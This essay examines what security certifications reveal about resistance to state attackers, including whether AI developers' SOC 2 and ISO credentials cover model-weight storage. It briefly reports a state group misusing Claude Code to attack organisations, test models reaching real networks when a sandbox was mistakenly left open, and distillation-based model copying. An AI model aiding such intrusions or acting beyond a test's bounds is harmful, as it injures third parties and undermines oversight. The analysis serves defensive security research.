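South Korea has a national certificate for information security management, ISMS, and an extended version, ISMS-P, that also covers personal data. The law firm Shin & Kim describes ISMS-P as modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002, so South Korea's experience is more relevant to ISO certification than the British or American figures are.

In October 2025 a Democratic Party lawmaker released figures showing that security breaches had risen by 50% at private companies and 75% at ISMS-certified companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy*. The lawmaker blamed the previous government, led by a rival party, for simplifying the certificate's requirements.

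These percentages measure growth in the number of breaches, not risk. For example, if breaches at certified companies had risen from 20 to 35, an increase of 75%, and the number of certified companies had also grown by 75%, the average risk would be unchanged. Certified companies could also have started with a much lower breach rate than the others and still have one now. Comparing the two groups would require the number of companies and breaches in each.

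The certified companies that suffered breaches include SK Telecom, a mobile operator hacked in 2025, and Coupang, an online retailer (Asia Business Daily, *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*). We could use the SK Telecom intrusion to judge resistance to state attackers only if we had good evidence that a state was responsible.

The breaches led the government to announce in late December 2025 that companies could lose their certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people. MLex's *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications* (2025) reports that the new rules took effect immediately and provided for audits after an incident. These audits focus on whether a company knows which of its systems face the internet, manages access rights and installs software fixes. A company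 that refuses them can also lose its certificate.

A broader reform followed in April 2026, aimed at what Shin & Kim call "the gap between paper compliance and actual security". Asia Business Daily reported that the government plans to replace mainly document-based assessments with on-site and continuous inspection, and to make certification compulsory for high-impact sectors such as telecoms. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea* says the requirement will apply from 1 July 2027 to private organisations that meet certain criteria.

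The reforms will also affect the statistics. If companies lose their certificates after large breaches, a later list of certificate holders will leave out some of the worst cases and make the scheme look better than it was. Researchers will need to record whether each company was certified on the day the attack began. Compulsory certification could make its effect on breaches easier to measure. If it applies only to companies above a certain size, researchers could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be similar in other respects.

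### Common attacks and state attacks

Judging by these figures, basic controls prevent many common attacks, and competent auditing probably helps companies keep those controls working. A certificate that requires specific controls, as Cyber Essentials and HITRUST do, is better evidence of this protection than one that lets the company choose its own. None of the studies reliably estimates how much any certificate reduces risk.

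Basic controls may also stop some state operations. Anne W writes that the British government designed Cyber Essentials after investigating attacks on several large organisations. It judged that capable attackers had carried out all of them using techniques that were not advanced, and that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. This is a good reason to have the controls, although, as at Equifax, a patient attacker could then have tried another route.

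Breach statistics cannot show whether certification helps against state attackers, because most of the recorded breaches have nothing to do with states. In Westland's initial sample of 388 American breaches, 53% were accidental disclosures or involved lost, discarded or stolen devices and papers, and only 27% involved hacking or malware. Westland also notes that state hackers can escape detection.

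Disclosure rules leave out other relevant cases, because American breach-notification laws mainly concern personal information. A company that loses only industrial designs or source code may not have to notify anyone. The non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) found that only 24% of notices in the first half of 2026 gave details of how the attackers got in. Several filings can also describe the same breach, which makes breaches harder to count. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 5,429 official filings from the same period described only 1,969 separate events.

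Known state attacks are also too rare for ordinary surveys to measure. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, while an estimated 612,000 UK businesses identified a breach or attack in DSIT's 2025 survey. Even if states had caused all 204 incidents, there would have been only one state attack for every 3,000 affected businesses.

Suppose that 0.1% of uncertified companies suffer a state breach each year and that certification halves the risk to 0.05%. A study would need to follow about 47,000 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. If only half of the breaches ever came to light, it would need about 94,000 in each group. A study could use fewer companies if it focused on likely targets, such as defence suppliers, which states attack more often.

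An ideal study would follow certified and uncertified companies for several years and record when each certificate began and which systems it covered. Investigators would search every company for intruders in the same way, whether or not it had reported a problem, and assess who was responsible for any intrusion. Because companies that seek certification may already differ from those that don't, a government could offer free certification to companies chosen at random and compare them with companies that had not received the offer.

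Some data on certification and incidents already exists for common attacks. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* asks organisations about their incidents and certificates over several years. In the fourth wave, 15% of businesses held Cyber Essentials Plus. Researchers could use the survey to see whether an organisation's incidents fell after certification, although organisations can only report the incidents they noticed.

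The government could also match its list of certified organisations against incident reports. Narayan (2025), a minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the department knows which organisations have Cyber Essentials but has no data on whether they reported an incident in the past year. For state attacks, intelligence agencies probably have the most useful records, because they sometimes discover an intrusion before the victim does. The agencies could compare their known victims with the certificate lists in secret and publish only the totals.

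## What AI developers' certificates tell outsiders about the security of model weights

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, too few for a study of breach rates. Outsiders therefore have to use public information, starting with a developer's certificates, to judge whether a state could steal its model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are the examples here because both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Other developers' certificates may cover more or less.

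### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates cover

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* and a help page from Anthropic give these details:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Type 2, for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Type 1 and Type 2, no period given |
| SOC 2 subjects | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy | Not listed |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
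| Other credentials | ISO 27017, 27018 and 27701; PCI DSS for parts of ChatGPT that handle payments | ISO/IEC 42001; a configuration for customers under US health-privacy law |
| Mention of training clusters, research systems or weight storage | None | None |
| Access to the SOC 2 report | Customers with an account on the portal | On request |

OpenAI's previous SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025, so its last two reports together cover 18 months without a gap. A full-year Type 2 report is better evidence than the three-month one that Fragment published. OpenAI also runs a bug bounty.

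All these credentials concern products. OpenAI tells visitors that its portal should give them confidence in its "ability to protect your data", meaning the customer's data, whereas the weights belong to the developer. A SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the company's commitments to its customers, and a commitment to keep a customer's files private does not cover protecting the weights from a foreign government.

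The same controls can still protect both. The servers behind an API must hold a copy of the model's weights to answer customers' questions, so an auditor who examines access to those servers is probably also examining access to that copy. The public cannot tell whether the auditors looked at the developer's other copies. The full SOC 2 reports may show this, but both companies restrict who can read them.

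### Copies of the weights outside the products

An audit limited to products on sale could leave out every server used to train a model and store its weights before release. A developer that saves one snapshot of the weights a day during a 90-day training run would have 90 snapshots before any customer used the model, and the last few may be almost as valuable as the finished version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, calls this kind of problem a boundary mismatch. A company may protect its public API well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training systems or weight storage comparatively exposed. An intruder could then copy the weights without touching the API. An auditor who examined only the API could describe it correctly and still mislead readers about the company's security.

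Developers also keep internal research models, early versions for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Some send weights to data centres that customers control, where protection depends partly on the customer. Each of these practices adds a place from which a spy could steal a model.

Government approval of a cloud service may not cover the AI developer's internal systems. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that US agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models through government-approved cloud services. The developers could therefore serve federal customers without applying the full set of security controls to their internal development environments.

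None of this establishes that OpenAI or Anthropic protects its research systems badly. Brundage and colleagues describe a general danger without attributing it to a named company. A developer might well guard its unreleased models more closely than its products, because they are worth more to a thief, but a certificate for the products would not show whether it does.

### What the developers say about states

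AI developers also publish safety policies, which deal with theft more directly. Brundage and colleagues reviewed policies from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that the policies fully covered information security as a category of risk. However, a company's policy can cover information security and still commit the company to protecting only against weaker attackers.

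Anthropic has been fairly specific about which attackers it has in mind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, with stricter measures for more capable models. In a report on one set of these measures, the ASL-3 standards, Anthropic says they aim partly to protect weights from theft.

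The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which the company would evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and only those state programmes that used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". An intelligence agency that studied Anthropic for a year and developed a new way in would be out of scope. Anthropic also promised robust controls against basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders.

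Readers can disagree about such definitions. In the discussion of the essay, someone who referred to "our RSP" argued that the attack was out of scope, and another participant disagreed. Developers also revise these policies, so a buyer should check the current version. Still, an outsider can learn more about state attackers from this wording than from a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, because it names them and sets a limit. A developer could meet that target and pass both audits without claiming to withstand a targeted state operation.

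More recently, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the filing, reports that Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company expects foreign governments and others to try harder to gain access to its newest models as their hacking abilities improve. This may refer partly to misuse of the service, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

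Johnson also reports that Anthropic admits it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and says it may do so again. The company says it is improving its security but must balance safety against commercial objectives and competitive pressure. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic was moving almost as fast as it could despite the risks it had listed.

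Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk, so Anthropic's disclosures aren't evidence that its defences are worse than a competitor's. The regulator has not passed judgment on the filing's accuracy, according to its cover. But Anthropic knows its own controls and holds the certificates in the table, and it still tells investors that its defences have had known gaps. Outsiders have no good reason to draw a more confident conclusion from the certificates than Anthropic does.

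The gap in capability between states and other attackers may also be shrinking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its case studies include an activist with stolen API keys and a state espionage operator, each of whom sustained a campaign against several victims. If individuals can now do what once took a team, a policy that assumes only states will develop new attacks leaves out more attackers than it did when the company wrote it.

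### Known incidents at AI developers

At least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. They think many similar cases probably remain unknown, based on what is publicly known about these companies' security and how hard it is to stop skilled attackers. Stolen research secrets are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model.

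Other incidents involving states or model copying did not require a break-in at the developer. Zhou recounts that Anthropic, in its share-offering documents, says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The hackers used the model as a tool and did not need its weights, so the episode is evidence of their interest in such models but only weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights.

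Anthropic also says that outsiders have tried to copy its models by sending large numbers of systematic queries and, in some cases, by distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Making such an imitation doesn't require access to the original weights. An auditor who checked the logins might find nothing wrong, because every query could come from a valid account. To stop this kind of copying, a developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use.

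In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mistake in its own testing. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had reached the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as poor passwords, and two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them.

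Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It reported no evidence of lasting harm or stolen information, and suspended tests that might reach the public internet. No weights left the company and no state took part. The incidents are relevant to weight security only because two specialist organisations believed that a network was closed when it was open. Developers who plan to keep their weights on isolated networks need someone to test the isolation, and an audit of their commercial products need not include a research environment like this one.

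### How far a certificate should change an estimate

Probability theory can show how much an outsider learns from a certificate. Suppose an outsider initially believes that 5% of frontier developers could resist a targeted state operation. Suppose also that 98% of those developers and 95% of the others hold a SOC 2 report. These figures are invented, but they reflect the fact that large suppliers usually have a report, however good or bad their defences are.

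In an imaginary group of 10,000 developers, 500 would be resistant, and 490 of those would have a report. Of the 9,500 others, 9,025 would have one. The share of resistant developers among those with a report is therefore

490 / (490 + 9,025) = 5.15%.

Among developers without a report, it is

10 / (10 + 475) = 2.1%.

Finding that a developer has a SOC 2 report barely changes the estimate, but finding that it has none cuts the estimate by more than half. Similarly, an outsider who instead started at 50% would move to 50.8% after seeing a report and to 28.6% after finding none.

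What matters is how much more often resistant developers have the evidence than the others do. The next table keeps the 5% starting point and compares a SOC 2 report with two kinds of evidence that would be harder to obtain, again with invented figures:

| Evidence | Resistant developers that have it | Others that have it | Estimate if a developer has it | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
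| A SOC 2 report | 98% | 95% | 5.15% | 2.1% |
| A full report that covers weight storage, with no serious exceptions | 90% | 30% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| A long test in which skilled attackers failed to take the weights | 80% | 5% | 45.7% | 1.1% |

Even the last kind of evidence leaves the estimate below 50%, because resistant developers were rare to begin with.

The meaning of a missing SOC 2 report depends on why it is missing. A developer that works only for a government might follow secret military rules and have no use for SOC 2. If only 80% of resistant developers had a report, against 95% of the others, a missing report would raise the estimated chance that a developer is resistant from 5% to 17.4%. A buyer should ask for the reason before treating the absence as a bad sign. For a company that sells to large businesses, the most likely explanations are less favorable, such as controls that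 are not ready for an audit.

A certificate can be much better evidence of a supplier's defences against ordinary criminals than of its resistance to state attackers. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a supplier has reasonable defences against ordinary criminals. If 98% of well-defended suppliers have a SOC 2 report but only 60% of poorly defended ones do, seeing the report raises the buyer's estimate from 50% to 62%, while finding none lowers it to about 5%.

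### What to look for in the full report

A defender of SOC 2 can fairly reply that the report was never meant to be read as a badge. Its description of the system, its list of controls and its test results could tell a careful reader a good deal about the weights, if they are in scope. OpenAI's portal also offers the company's ISO certificate and lists its Statement of Applicability. Someone with access to a developer's documents could look for the following:

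- **Systems in scope.** The description should name the training clusters, research systems and stores of finished and unfinished models. If it names only the servers behind a product, the other copies are outside the audit.
- **Other companies' buildings.** A developer may carve out its cloud host, and customers may hold weights in their own data centres. The reader then needs those companies' reports too.
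- **People who can copy the weights.** A control that restricts access to "authorised personnel" could cover 15 people or 1,500. It also matters whether one of them can act alone.
- **Limits on outgoing data.** The controls should say how the developer would stop a very large transfer, or at least notice it.
- **The auditor's tests.** The results should show whether the auditor inspected the settings on the storage system or only a policy.
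- **Exceptions near the weights.** A late review of who can open the weight store matters more than a late training course, though both may appear as one line in the results.
- **Penetration tests.** The summary should show whether the testers tried to reach the weights and whether they started with an employee's access.
- **The end date.** A data centre that opened after 30 June 2026 would not have been part of OpenAI's latest audit period.
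- **Accepted risks.** If the developer will share the relevant part of its ISO risk assessment, the reader can see whether it lists theft by a state and what the developer decided to do.

The full report behind a certificate is much more useful than the certificate itself, because the details can be alarming or reassuring. But developers have a good reason to withhold them: a document that explained exactly where the weights are, who can copy them and which alarms protect them would help a thief. Several recent proposals would instead have someone independent examine the secret details and publish a conclusion.

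### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal models and the way it makes security decisions. Theft of weights is one of the risks they would cover. To tell readers how far to trust the findings, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in this table are their forecasts from January 2026:

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | When auditors could do it | What it could add about weights |
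|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly outside access to one AI system, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible | Little, because auditors rely heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, details of past incidents and interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Basic failures of security controls in the areas sampled |
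| AAL-3 | Several years; access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Direct checks of all important security procedures |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception, including tests that take hardware apart |

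The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the strength of the developer's defences. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a developer protects its weights badly. A buyer would need to know both the level and the finding, for example that an AAL-2 audit had judged a developer to be at RAND's SL3.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 would do little for a buyer worried about theft by a state. Its auditors mainly test what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, and cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. The proposal includes METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, and that review dealt with the dangers of a model's behaviour.

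AAL-2 would be a bigger improvement, because auditors would base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They would still assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors would drop most such assumptions but could not rule out tampering in the hardware supply chain, one route a state might use.

Money is probably not the main obstacle for a large developer. The $1 million estimate for AAL-2 is about 0.5% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, and close to the $900,000 a year in extra fees that Schoenfeld associated with SOC audits at large American companies. The authors call their cost figures highly uncertain, and automation could lower them or better testing could raise them.

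Giving auditors access is harder, because an auditor who can inspect every system becomes a target for spies, who might find a small audit firm easier to break into than the developer. The proposal suggests that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that different people see different secrets. Software that lets auditors run tests without seeing the protected material might also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

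Brundage and colleagues also consider who pays the auditor, citing Enron and Wirecard, where financial auditors depended on a few large clients and missed or tolerated fraud. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a non-profit body to supervise auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which stand to gain from more auditing.

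A developer also has to agree to an audit or be forced to undergo one. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, gained the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not used that power when TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared.

### RAND's comparison of governance models

Who should set the rules and enforce them is the subject of the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. They examined seven American security programmes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. From these they designed four models for AI developers and rated each one:

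| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood that developers comply | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

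RAND rates industry-led certification medium-low on security because developers would join voluntarily. A demanding standard would keep some of them away, so the certifying body would be tempted to lower it. RAND considers the incentives to join weak, mainly peer pressure and the damage to a company's reputation if it lacks the certificate. The payment-card industry wrote its own security standard, PCI DSS, but RAND argues that enforcement in such schemes still depends on powers granted by government, which an AI industry body would not have.

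The study also gives the opposite argument, that developers know their own systems and their experts might pick measures that give the most protection for the money. A more difficult control is not always a better one. Companies might also take rules they helped write more seriously than a regulator's rules, which can lead staff to do only the minimum needed to pass.

Under the government-enforced model, a developer that trained an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would face the strictest requirements, including one to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, stealing or altering the weights. Inspectors would visit, and hackers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could attack the developer's systems to test them. A critical violation could bring a fine of at least $10 million, with further penalties for each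 day it continued. A pass would give buyers direct evidence about resistance to state attackers, because the standard would specify that threat and the testers would imitate it.

It would also have the greatest drawbacks. RAND warns that strict rules could slow innovation and put smaller companies at a disadvantage, and that the government may lack the expertise to keep the rules up to date. The study does not estimate the total cost to developers.

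Under the federal authorisation model, security requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data, reaching the equivalent of SL5 for secret and top-secret material. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so at first no developer might qualify for the top tier. Developers could avoid the programme by not selling to the government, or seek only its lowest tier.

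All the ratings are judgments about programmes that do not exist, and they are not entirely consistent. The industry-led model scores high in the summary for limiting the burden on developers, but that burden is listed as moderate in a more detailed comparison. The order of the security ratings is easier to defend because it follows from who has to take part and who can punish a failure.

RAND's proposed industry body would still go further than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 in some respects. It would write specific controls for AI developers, drawing on RAND's benchmarks for protecting weights, and keep a public register of certified models. If a developer failed to correct a fault, the body could suspend its certificate and publish a summary of what went wrong.
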